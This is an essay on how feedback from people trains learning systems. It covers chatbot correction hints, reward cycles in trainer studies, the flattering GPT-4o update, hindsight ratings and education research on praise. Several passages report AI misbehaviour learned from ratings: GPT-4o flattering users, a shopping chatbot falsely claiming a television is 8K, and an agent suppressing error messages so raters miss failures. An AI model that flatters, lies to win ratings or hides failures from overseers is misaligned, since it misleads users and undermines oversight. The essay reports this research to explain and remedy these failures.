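Suppose a user has complained about bold text. At the start of a line, the model would open bold text with probability 60% and write a plain word with probability 30%. With the hint "avoid bold", those probabilities become 10% and 75%. If training considers only these two options, their weights are 0.67 and 0.33. With C = 1, the log difference for bold is clipped from −1.79 to −1, and the log difference for the plain word is 0.92. The resulting pushes are −0.67 and +0.31, so the model learns to use the plain word here. A score of −1 alone would have made every token in the answer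 less likely, including those unrelated to the complaint.

### What the hints added

Wang and colleagues tested this with simulated users. A larger language model played a student who didn't want homework answers to look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The opening message of each session didn't mention the user's preference. The researchers counted how many sessions it took before the assistant's first answer satisfied the user three times in a row.

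| Method | All three users together | Each user separately |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Mem0 and Cognee store information about users without changing the model. They did as well as the full method when each user had a separate model, but clearly worse when the three users shared one.

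Hints alone were the slowest method by far. This seems at odds with the classroom finding that information-rich feedback has the largest average effects. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a hint contains more information than a score, but many replies contain no correction to make a hint from. Adding hints to scores still cut the number of sessions by about a quarter or more, so the model evidently learned something from the hints that it didn't learn from the scores.

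The quality of the hint mattered too. The judge writes three candidates, and the system keeps the one that changes the model's list of likely tokens the least, because training becomes unstable when a hint moves the predictions too far. The rule worked well in practice. With a larger model, the full method took about 12 sessions with hints chosen this way and 16 with hints picked at random, which was roughly as many as with scores alone. The system also had to compare several possible tokens at each point. When it considered only the token the model had used, the average rose from about 10 sessions to 31.

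These results would be messier with real users, because each simulated user had a single fixed preference that a simple rule could check, such as a minimum length or the presence of a phrase like "well done!" Real users change their minds, and some will mislead the system on purpose. Wang and colleagues warn that false corrections could poison the model and that a personalised model might store private information.

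Guidance can also be mistaken for dissatisfaction. The method treats a repeated request as a sign that the user is dissatisfied, which it often is. But a tenant who likes a draft letter and writes "now make it firmer" may be moving on to the next step. If the judge scores that as −1, training will discourage a good first draft, and the hint will teach the model to begin with a firm letter that nobody had asked for yet. The simulated users asked for changes when an answer broke their one rule, so they could hardly test whether the judge can tell a complaint from a next step.

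### Related methods

Other groups train on written feedback in much the same way. As Wang and colleagues describe it, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) also adds corrective information to the prompt and trains the model towards the result, but uses fixed datasets instead of live conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Buening and colleagues, 2026) learns from live use, and puts the user's reply straight into the prompt instead of extracting a hint from it. This avoids relying on a judge's summary, which may be wrong, but the model has to find the correction in whatever the user wrote.

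*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of evaluation and guidance, using conversations between real customers and a shopping assistant on the Chinese site JD.com. The researchers trained one version of the assistant on purchases, rewarding it for ranking the purchased item near the top. They trained another on what customers wrote next, using self-distillation.

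Before training, the assistant ranked the purchased item first in 27% of cases. Training on purchases raised this to 41%, but training on replies left it at 28%. Replies did more to improve revised answers. The share that dealt with the customer's complaint rose from 54% to 60% with replies, compared with 57% with purchases. Training on purchases first and then replies gave the best result on both measures, at 42% and 60%. These results make sense because a purchase shows which product was right, while a reply shows what was wrong with the answer.

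The second measure is less reliable than the first, because the same language model identified the complaints and judged whether the new answers had resolved them. The results for each type of complaint also don't match Zhang and colleagues' description. They say that explicit criticism, where a customer points out a broken requirement, was among the types that improved most, but in their table, training on replies alone left its success rate unchanged at 52%. They also call plain rejections the hardest type, yet the assistant had its highest success rate on these, about 80%. Perhaps the model is more likely to judge a complaint resolved when the customer hasn't said what was wrong.

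### What real users write back

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied how much guidance ordinary conversations contain. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. They counted praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing out a mistake and saying how to correct it, and asking for missing information. More than half of the labelled messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise.

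*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a much lower figure from WildFeedback, a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which feedback was found in under 4%. Much of the gap probably comes from how feedback was counted. Liu and colleagues' sample contained only conversations that continued past the first answer, and they counted a rephrased question as feedback. Automatic detection also misses a lot. When Liu and colleagues had a language model label the same conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback they found by hand.

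They then tested whether the content of negative replies is useful for training. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote two sets of new answers to 20,000 requests that had drawn a negative reply. It was given the reply for one set and only the request for the other. The researchers trained two small models from 2023 on each set. Including the reply helped in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a test of short questions. It hurt in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, and in the worst case the score fell from 52 to 32.

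Liu and colleagues suggest that training on what users wanted but hadn't said may teach a model to follow explicit instructions less closely. This seems plausible, because the model learns to answer the first message using information the user gave only in the second. For example, if one person asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan, the model learns to leave out cheese even for users who aren't vegan.

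### Noise, or a signal that models miss?

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued that replies are much more useful than this suggests. They inserted mistakes into good answers, for example by changing a database command that deletes inactive users into one that deletes all users. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with different amounts of simulated feedback, and checked how often the mistake disappeared.

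| What the feedback contained | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B (a smaller model) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 49% |
| That something was wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What was wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Even just telling the model that it was wrong helped, but guidance on how to fix the mistake helped about three times as much. With feedback from real conversations, the share of problems solved rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

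Earlier studies may have missed this benefit because they relied on language models to compare the answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed an inserted mistake only with the help of feedback. Another strong model, acting as judge, preferred the corrected answer in just 55% of them. Models seem to have trouble recognising the same mistakes they have trouble fixing. When Gemini 3 Flash judged a set of repairs, it was right 88% of the time on mistakes it could fix alone and 72% of the time on mistakes it had needed feedback to fix. The "unique signal" in the paper's title is the information that the user has and the model lacks.

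The evidence is strongest for the inserted mistakes, where human checkers mostly agreed with the automatic verdicts on whether a problem had been solved. The gains on real feedback are much less certain, because the checkers agreed with the verdicts on real conversations only slightly more than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Biased judges probably can't explain all of Liu and colleagues' results either. GPT-4 graded both of their tests. On the first, it usually preferred the models trained with replies, but on the second it always preferred the other models. A general bias against answers based on feedback would have shown up on both tests.

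A better explanation is that the two studies used replies differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a reply to repair the answer it was about and did no training. They first removed feedback that expressed a personal wish, like the vegan one, which left only 48% of the real examples. Liu and colleagues trained on negative replies without that filter. So a reply can be very good guidance for its own conversation, but about half the time it would be a mistake to teach it to a model that serves everyone.

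### Why users leave so much out

Many replies are also too vague to be much use as guidance. Sharma and colleagues quote "wrong" and "The flow is not natural" as typical examples. They find this puzzling, because the same people often give colleagues and pupils specific, helpful advice.

They interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and grouped the obstacles under four headings: common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. The tenant, for example, can't tell the chatbot that it has the date wrong without knowing the legal deadline for returning a deposit. Sharma and colleagues also cite research in organisations suggesting that people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort and the social drawbacks.

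If so, better interfaces should bring better guidance. Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, a chatbot with six features meant to remove the obstacles, and had 20 people use both it and ordinary ChatGPT. The participants gave more and better feedback with FeedbackGPT.

Thomaz had found a simpler aid in Sophie's Kitchen. In one version of the game, Sophie looked back and forth between the objects she was considering before she acted. Players who saw this gave less guidance when she had few options and more when she had many.

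## Encouragement, praise and silence

Players sent Sophie, the simulated robot in the baking game, some rewards to guide her and may have sent others to encourage her.

Encouragement is meant to keep the learner trying, but it is easy to confuse with lenient evaluation because both give weak work a high mark. Suppose a teacher gives 7 out of 10 to an essay that most teachers would give 5. A lenient teacher would give that essay 7 whoever wrote it, so anyone who knew the teacher's habits could correct the mark by subtracting 2. An encouraging teacher might give it 7 because the pupil who wrote it is close to giving up, but give it 5 if it came from a confident pupil. To correct that teacher's marks, you would have to know which pupils the teacher was worried about.

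Many teachers seem to praise in this way. Brophy concluded in a 1981 analysis that much classroom praise depends more on what teachers think a pupil needs than on how well the pupil has done. Teachers often don't intend it as reinforcement, and its meaning depends on the context and on whether the teacher's manner matches the words.

Chalk and Bizo (2004) cite a different definition, in which encouragement points out something the pupil has done well and urges improvement, while praise emphasises the pupil's status relative to others. Like Hattie and Timperley's grid, this definition classifies remarks by their content rather than their purpose.

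Encouragement is harder for a reward learner to deal with than uniform generosity. A rater who adds 2 points to everything doesn't change which of two answers scores higher, but encouragement goes mostly to weak work. If a good answer deserves 8 and gets 8, while a struggling learner's answer deserves 5 and gets 9, a system that takes the scores literally will favour the worse answer.

### More reward than punishment

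On average, 69.8% of the rewards that players sent Sophie were positive. Most players were already giving mostly positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before she was behaving correctly. This counted against Thomaz and colleagues' initial assumption that the rewards were mostly positive because she was improving.

Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. Players may have treated Sophie as a social being who needed motivation, and felt bad about punishing her. Several said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. Alternatively, players may have stopped punishing her because it didn't seem to work. A Q-learning program changes its estimates after a punishment but shows no immediate reaction, so it can seem to ignore the player. The researchers planned to test this by having Sophie undo her last action when a player punished her.

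Later evidence suggests that the second explanation is incomplete. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) looked again at data from 46 people who had trained TAMER programs to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. TAMER acts on the feedback it expects for its next action, so a punishment can change its behaviour quickly. Even so, 45 of the 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. The eight Tetris trainers whose programs couldn't clear even ten lines a game still gave mostly positive reward.

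But the learner's response does affect the feedback people give. In a later experiment, Knox and Stone had people train programs that gave nearly full weight to future rewards, and most trainers punished more than they rewarded. One trainer, whose program gave future rewards somewhat less weight, complained that the reward key got little response and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." People seem to start out generous and become harsher if rewards don't work.

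### What surplus reward does to a literal learner

A trainer can create a positive reward cycle just by being generous. Suppose the trainer's rewards average 0.5 per step wherever the learner goes, and the discount factor is 0.99. Wandering forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, while walking 19 steps to the goal is worth only about 8.7, because the rewards stop on arrival. To make arriving worthwhile, the trainer would have to add about 50 points to the reward for the last step, which would take about 50 key presses at 1 point each.

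Knox and Stone tested how often this happens. They used the recorded feedback of the 19 people who had trained the simulated car to model each person's rewards, then had a new program maximise the rewards each model predicted. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance with no discounting, and 18 did with a discount factor of 0.99. The programs collected more predicted reward when they failed than when they reached the top of the hill.

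Those trainers had been teaching TAMER, which ignores future rewards, so their feedback may have suited only TAMER. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people taught a robot to cross a 30-tile maze, and each robot learned with the discount factor it would later use. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive reward cycle. (The article's introduction to the experiments gives the share as 86.6%, but 35 out of 42 is 83.3%.) The seven trainers who avoided cycles had all given at least 1.6 times as much punishment as reward, but half of the trainers whose feedback was mostly negative still created cycles.

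Ignoring future rewards, as TAMER does, avoids these cycles, but the trainer has to approve each step of the route. Another remedy is to let the rewards continue after the goal. In a further experiment, a robot that reached the goal went straight back to the start and kept receiving rewards. A bonus of c per step then adds c / (1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so it can't favor wandering over reaching the goal. Far-sighted robots now learned about as well as short-sighted ones, and they had learned more about the task. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained robots with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way to the goal, while none of those with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

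This worked because the maze was small enough for the robot to keep re-evaluating every tile. Knox and Stone also tried a program that mainly updated its estimates for nearby tiles, as programs in larger worlds usually have to. It needed a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for the original. The likely reason is that praise had made familiar tiles look good, while tiles the program had never considered still had a value of zero.

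### How pupils interpret praise

People interpret praise rather than just counting it. If a teacher praises 80% of good drawings and 80% of bad ones, the praise is no evidence of whether a drawing is good. Young children seem to understand this. Asaba and colleagues reported in 2018 that children gave more weight to praise from a teacher who had praised only good work than from one who had praised everything. The review *The effects of praise on children's intrinsic motivation* (2002) also treats sincerity as a condition for praise to help. It concludes that praise can strengthen children's own motivation, weaken it or leave it unchanged, depending partly on what they infer from it about why they succeeded.

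Praise can even suggest that the teacher thinks the pupil has low ability. In a scenario that Meyer and colleagues introduced in 1979, two pupils pass an easy test, and the teacher praises pupil A but says nothing special to pupil B. Both then fail a hard test, and the teacher blames B but not A. Participants read the scenario and judge how able the teacher thinks each pupil is. *The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame* (Kaspar and Stelz, 2013) reports that an average of 64% of participants across several studies concluded that the teacher thought B was more able.

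Psychologists have proposed three routes to that conclusion:

- **Effort.** People praise effort and blame the lack of it. If A had to work hard for the same result, A must be less able.
- **Conversation.** The teacher has treated identical results differently. Readers who assume that the teacher is communicating cooperatively, in Grice's sense, look for a message and find one about ability.
- **Expectation.** The teacher expected less of A, so A's pass was a pleasant surprise and B's failure was a disappointment.

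A 1992 experiment supported the effort account over the conversational one, though defenders of the conversational account disputed its methods. But a 1985 study by Hofer is evidence against the effort account, because readers drew the same conclusion after learning that both pupils had tried equally hard. The three accounts are compatible, and readers may use more than one.

The effect requires a teacher who knows the pupils' abilities, and children under nine don't show it. The scenario also combines praise, blame and a direct comparison between two pupils, so it doesn't show that praise for an easy task is insulting on its own. Most of the evidence concerns what onlookers think the teacher believes, but some comes from real lessons. In a study by Tacke and Linder (1981), pupils whose teachers didn't praise their answers in memory exercises came to rate their own memory more highly over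 twelve lessons, unlike pupils who were praised for the same answers.

### Praise for being clever

In one survey, 85% of parents thought they needed to praise their children's ability for the children to feel smart. Mueller and Dweck (1998) argued in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* that this praise backfires when the child later fails.

In the first of their six studies, 128 children aged 10 to 12 spent four minutes on ten pattern puzzles. The experimenter told all of them that they had done very well and had solved at least 80% of the puzzles they answered, whatever their real score. The experimenter also told 41 children that they must be smart at these problems and another 41 that they must have worked hard, but added nothing for the remaining 46. The experimenter then gave all the children a harder set and told them that they had done a lot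 worse. The children rated how much they had enjoyed the puzzles and how much they would like to take them home, explained why they had had trouble, and did a third set as easy as the first.

Across the studies, children praised for intelligence responded worse to failure than children praised for effort. They enjoyed the puzzles less, were less keen to continue, more often blamed a lack of ability, and solved fewer puzzles afterwards. Mueller and Dweck argue that the praise taught them to treat a score as a measure of how smart they were. A child who has learned this has reason to take a low score as a sign of low intelligence.

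Some earlier experiments had found that praise for ability worked better than praise for effort, but those experiments mostly involved children who kept succeeding. *Person versus process praise and criticism (1999)*, which Dweck co-wrote, reports results that agree with Mueller and Dweck's. In one of its studies, 64 young children acted out successful tasks and heard praise for themselves, for the result or for how they had done the task. Children praised for themselves reacted more helplessly to a later setback than children praised for how they had done the task.

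Independent evidence is less favourable. Li and Bates repeated the procedure with schoolchildren in China and reported in 2019 that they had found little or no support for the idea that praising intelligence harms children's response to failure. It is still plausible that children draw conclusions about themselves from praise, as the work on Meyer's scenario suggests, but it is doubtful that one sentence of praise from a stranger reliably changes how many puzzles they solve.

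### What silence tells the learner

In Meyer's scenario, the teacher's silence after pupil B passes the easy test suggests that the teacher expected B to pass. A dog trainer's silence often suggests that the dog has made a mistake, because many trainers give treats for correct behaviour and withhold them for mistakes.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), built programs that use this. Their model describes a trainer by two numbers. One, μ₊, is the probability of staying silent after an action that the trainer thinks is right, and the other, μ₋, is the probability of staying silent after one that the trainer thinks is wrong. If the trainer never misjudges an action, Bayes' rule gives

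P(wrong | silence) = μ₋P(wrong) / [μ₋P(wrong) + μ₊P(right)]

Suppose a trainer praises 80% of right actions and punishes 20% of wrong ones, so that μ₊ = 0.2 and μ₋ = 0.8. If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the probability that it was wrong, given silence, is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. If the trainer instead praises 20% of right actions and punishes 80% of wrong ones, an action met with silence is 80% likely to be right. If the trainer is silent equally often after right and wrong actions, the learner can't use silence to infer whether an action was right.

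The probability that silence follows a mistake also depends on how good the learner already is. If 90% of its actions are right, silence from the first trainer raises the probability of a mistake from 10% to only 31%. Trainers' errors matter less. If the first trainer misjudges 8.5% of actions, the average in Loftin and colleagues' volunteer studies, the original 80% probability of a mistake falls to 75%.

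### Teaching a dog to chase rats

In those studies, volunteers taught a cartoon dog to guard a field. Every two seconds a rat approached from one of 12 places, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The volunteer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Many volunteers came from online groups for dog trainers.

The first study compared three learning programs. Two treated feedback as a number to maximise, but one ignored silence and the other counted it as a reward of zero. The third, called SABL, treated each response as evidence about which direction was right. The dog learned all 12 correct responses in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two.

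This result supports the communicative reading, but it doesn't show that silence is useful. SABL assumed that its trainers were equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong actions, so it learned nothing from silence either. Its advantage must have come from how it interpreted the rewards and punishments.

The second study properly tests the role of silence by comparing SABL with I-SABL, which infers each trainer's habits during training. Once explicit feedback has shown which way the dog should run for some of the rats, I-SABL can infer whether the trainer tends to stay silent after right or wrong responses to them, then use that to interpret silence about the other rats. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL.

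A wrong assumption about silence can be worse than ignoring it. Loftin and colleagues also ran simulated trainers in a larger grid world and counted the steps each program needed to identify what the trainer wanted:

| What the program assumed | Trainer responds to both | Trainer mostly rewards | Trainer mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (I-SABL infers it) | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| Responds to both, so silence is ignored | 47 | 153 | 191 |
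| Mostly rewards | 67 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Mostly punishes | 66 | Usually failed | 51 |

The failures occurred when the program took silence after a mistake for approval, or silence after a correct action for criticism.

No single assumption would suit every trainer. In the volunteer studies, trainers mostly rewarded in 125 sessions, responded to both right and wrong actions in 93, mostly punished in 6, and rarely responded in 3. The 2014 paper gives these as numbers of participants, but Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) correct this to training sessions in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*. They also repeated the task on Mechanical Turk, where few people would have been recruited for their experience with dogs. Those trainers responded to both right and wrong actions in 151 sessions with the dog and mostly rewarded in only 25.

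Loftin and colleagues' model doesn't account for encouragement. It assumes that a trainer who praises a wrong action has either misjudged it or pressed the wrong key. Suppose instead that a kind trainer knowingly praises 60% of wrong actions as well as 80% of right ones, and never punishes. If an action is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the probability that it was right is only 57% after praise, while the probability that it was wrong is 67% after silence. The learner would therefore get more information from this trainer's silence than from their praise.

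Silence from chatbot users contains much less information, because they rarely rate answers. If a user gives a thumbs-up to 1% of good answers and a thumbs-down to 2% of bad ones, silence lowers the probability that an answer was bad from 50% to 49.7%. Counting every unrated answer as a failure, or as a success, would add mostly noise.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had trained the flattering version of GPT-4o partly on users' clicks. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

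The click signal and the other changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

A small change in weights can be enough for that. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the click signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If clicks make up 20% of the total weight, the honest reply wins 0.8 to 0.4. At 40%, the flattering reply wins 0.8 to 0.6. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, but they show how a signal that is harmless at a low weight can change the result at a higher one.

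OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the model's sycophancy. None of the tests the company used to approve a release measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the approval of users in a small trial. OpenAI's trials of this kind measure clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the company was judging the model partly by clicks, which it had also used in training.

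None of this shows what users meant. OpenAI said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it didn't say what a thumbs-up usually means or publish a breakdown of why people clicked. Someone who gave a flattering reply a thumbs-up may have judged it accurate, enjoyed reading it, or wanted to say thank you.

The chatbot probably learned to flatter mainly because users liked the encouragement it gave them, rather than because they were trying to encourage it. People who click out of kindness would be expected to click on clumsy replies as well as flattering ones, which would not teach a model to flatter. The results of the trial fit this explanation but don't prove it.

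If so, the clicks may have been a fairly accurate record of what people enjoyed at the time, and the mistake was to treat them as a measure of what was good for people. This fits OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which the company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with replies that people enjoy and later regret, but it would help less when someone never finds out that the praise was undeserved. To find out what the clicks meant, OpenAI could have asked a sample of users why they clicked and, a week later, whether the reply had helped.

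## Expectation: feedback that rests on a forecast

A user who rates a chatbot's advice right after getting it can only guess whether it will help, so the rating depends on what they expect to happen. A week later, they may know whether it helped.

The tenant who wants a deposit back could have three kinds of expectation. They may approve a letter because they expect the landlord to pay, and change their mind when the landlord refuses. They may approve a half-completed court form because they expect the chatbot to fill in the rest correctly, and change their mind when they see the result. Or they may write "I expect better than this, and I know you can do it", which sets a standard for the next letter and works if that letter is better.

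### Advice that nobody has tried yet

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that when people rate a chatbot's advice before following it, the chatbot has an incentive to make them too optimistic. If training rewards the chatbot for satisfying a customer at the end of a conversation, it can score well by raising the customer's expectations of a purchase instead of helping them make a better one.

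Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in the shop has it. A suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If a chatbot falsely claims that one set is 8K, and the customer is 90% convinced, they expect buying it to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The honest answer leads to no purchase and is worth 0, so a customer who rates the answer immediately would rate the lie higher. Once they have plugged the television in, they find that the purchase is worth −1.

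The remedy is to collect the rating after the outcome is known. Waiting for real outcomes is slow and can expose people to harm, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A simulated customer decides what to buy, and a language model, used as a world model, predicts the result. The judge rates the conversation after seeing that result.

The world model doesn't have to be perfect to remove the reward for lying. Even if it wrongly gave the television a 30% chance of being 8K, buying would score −0.4, and nothing the chatbot told the customer could raise that 30%. But if the world model wrongly put the chance at 90%, training would teach the chatbot to recommend a useless television.

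Liang and colleagues tested the method on small open models that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger language model served as the judge and the world model. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the customers' decisions fell. In the shopping task, real value ended below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and real value rose together.

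Next, 200 people each shopped with one of two trained chatbots. They rated the service after deciding what to buy, and again after those who bought something had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
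| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would think the two chatbots were equally good. People who bought nothing got no new information before the second rating, so the drop from 3.74 to 2.65 must have come mainly from buyers.

The task suited the method because each shopper had one assigned requirement, and a product sheet could show whether the television met it. A letter to a landlord, by contrast, may take months to work, and the result depends on the landlord. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations. Luck also affects feedback given in hindsight, but averaging many simulated outcomes reduces its influence, which waiting for one real outcome doesn't do.

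It is easier to ask for the forecast openly. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) asked expert raters to imagine someone following the advice consistently for the next few months. That makes it clearer what the raters were judging, but doesn't make them better at predicting.

### One goal, two expected endings

A rater who compares two clips of a robot at work has to guess how each would have continued. (Players who rewarded Sophie for a bowl she hadn't touched were looking ahead too, but in order to direct her.)

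Suppose two neighbours want a delivery robot to bring a parcel to the door as quickly as possible. The robot scores 10 for delivery and loses 1 for each step. In clip A, it takes two steps and stops at the back gate. In clip B, it takes three steps and stops on the front path, three steps from the door. One neighbour thinks the gate is open, so the robot would need one more step to reach the door. The other thinks the gate is locked, so the robot would need eight.

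| Rater's belief | Clip A (back gate) | Clip B (front path) | Preferred clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate is open | −2 + 9 = 7 | −3 + 7 = 4 | A |
| The gate is locked | −2 + 2 = 0 | −3 + 7 = 4 | B |

With these scores, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the first neighbour picks A about 95% of the time and the second picks B about 98% of the time, even though they want the same thing.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, call this score the bootstrapped return. It adds the rewards r within the clip to V(s_T), the rater's own estimate of the reward still to come from the state where the clip ends:

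score = r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{T−1} + V(s_T)

Partial return leaves out V, so it predicts that both neighbours will usually prefer A, which takes one fewer step. Regret takes the future into account but assumes that the rater can predict it correctly. If the gate is really locked, a learner that assumes regret has to explain why people would choose a dead end, and may infer that they want the robot to be at the gate.

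A learner that estimates r and V separately can avoid this mistake by attributing the neighbours' shared dislike of extra steps to r and their disagreement about the gate to V. Clips that end in the same place make this easier because V cancels out. If the neighbours compared a two-step route to the gate with a four-step route, each would choose the shorter one about 88% of the time.

Marklund and Van Roy tried this on a five-by-five grid with two simulated raters. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed it could walk through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The raters made different choices, yet the learner recovered nearly the same rewards from each. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to get the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using clips with the same ending made learning faster.

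That is a lot of comparisons for 25 squares, and hardly any real person will make 15,000 choices. The two raters need separate estimates of V, because pooling their choices would mix incompatible beliefs. The simulated raters also chose exactly as the model assumed. The method does still work if people actually judge by partial return, because the learner can set V to zero everywhere and recover their goal.

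### What the rater thinks the learner can do

Raters can disagree because they have different expectations of how well a system will perform. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a quick road along a cliff or a slower, safer one. A rater who expects perfect driving should prefer the cliff road. If the car drives less well than that after training, the rater's preference could send it over the edge.

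An experiment tested whether such beliefs affect ratings. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third saw neither. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, but faster in one than in the other. After attention checks, 46 people remained in each group.

People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would show the stronger preference for caution about two-thirds of the time. The group that saw neither video did not differ significantly from the other two. The analysis kept only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. A crash might also make people warier of driving in general, though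 participants who saw it wrote more critical comments about the car itself.

This differs from judging an action against what the learner usually does, because the rater is predicting what the learner will do next. It raises the question of whether raters should assume an ideal learner. Dandekar and colleagues simulated this on a grid with cliffs, using learners that sometimes moved at random. Learners usually did best when the simulated raters knew about the random moves. For a learner that moved at random half the time, the average return was −7.36 with these raters and −8.45 with raters who assumed perfect execution. But for a learner that moved at random only 10% of the time, raters who assumed perfect execution produced the better return (3.11 against 1.47).

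Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters the learner's current behaviour before asking for comparisons. The examples should be representative, because a selection that hid the failures would manipulate the raters.

### When part of the work is hidden

A rater who knows the learner well still has to guess what it does out of sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages.

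Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the error appears in the log and −6 if the agent hides the error, because a hidden fault is harder to repair. Skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log contains nothing about the program, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. A rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10% will value that log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. That is far better than −5, so the agent learns to hide errors. Hiding an error gets a better rating than showing it unless the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above about 83%.

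Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite mistake can happen when a successful installation leaves no trace in the log. A suspicious rater won't give the agent credit for it, so the agent may learn to print pages of detail that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time for planning next steps.

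They prove that, in a limited sense, these are the only ways to go wrong. If the policy that looks best to the raters is not truly the best, and the best policy doesn't look best to them, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with the second. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

Knowing what the rater believes helps a learner only sometimes. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. The rater will value the log at 6 if both cases are worth 6, but also if success with suppression is worth 10 and success without suppression is worth 2. The learner can't tell which is true, however many more ratings it gets, and if it wrongly settles on the second, it will suppress messages on purpose.

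In four small simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best policy. A learner that accounted for what the rater could see found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck.

Showing raters more of the agent's behavior is a more dependable remedy. Developers could combine quick ratings of the log with some slower ratings of everything the agent did. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting raters question the agent, but nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that its answers match the information it has.

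### What teachers expect of their pupils

An expectation can also change the learner's behaviour. *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968) describes an experiment in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an American elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make unusual intellectual progress. In fact, they had picked about a fifth of the pupils at random. Over the year, the named pupils gained about 12 IQ points on average and the others about 8, with most of the difference in the two youngest grades.

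The pupils hadn't heard the prediction, so any effect must have come from how the teachers treated them. Later researchers have mostly found smaller effects. Jussim and Harber's review, *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005), puts the typical correlation at 0.1 to 0.2, or an effect size of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. That would be 2 to 5 marks on the war essay. Jussim and Harber also suggest that teachers' expectations may predict results mostly because the teachers are right about their pupils.

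Other averages range from 0.11, in a 1984 analysis by Stephen Raudenbush, to 0.70, in a 1978 review that Rosenthal co-wrote. Raudenbush found that false information had less effect on teachers who already knew the pupils well, presumably because they had better evidence. In a later book chapter, *Teacher Expectations*, Jussim argues that the larger effects in small published studies probably reflect random noise, since small studies that find no effect are hard to publish.

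### Criticism that comes with a reason

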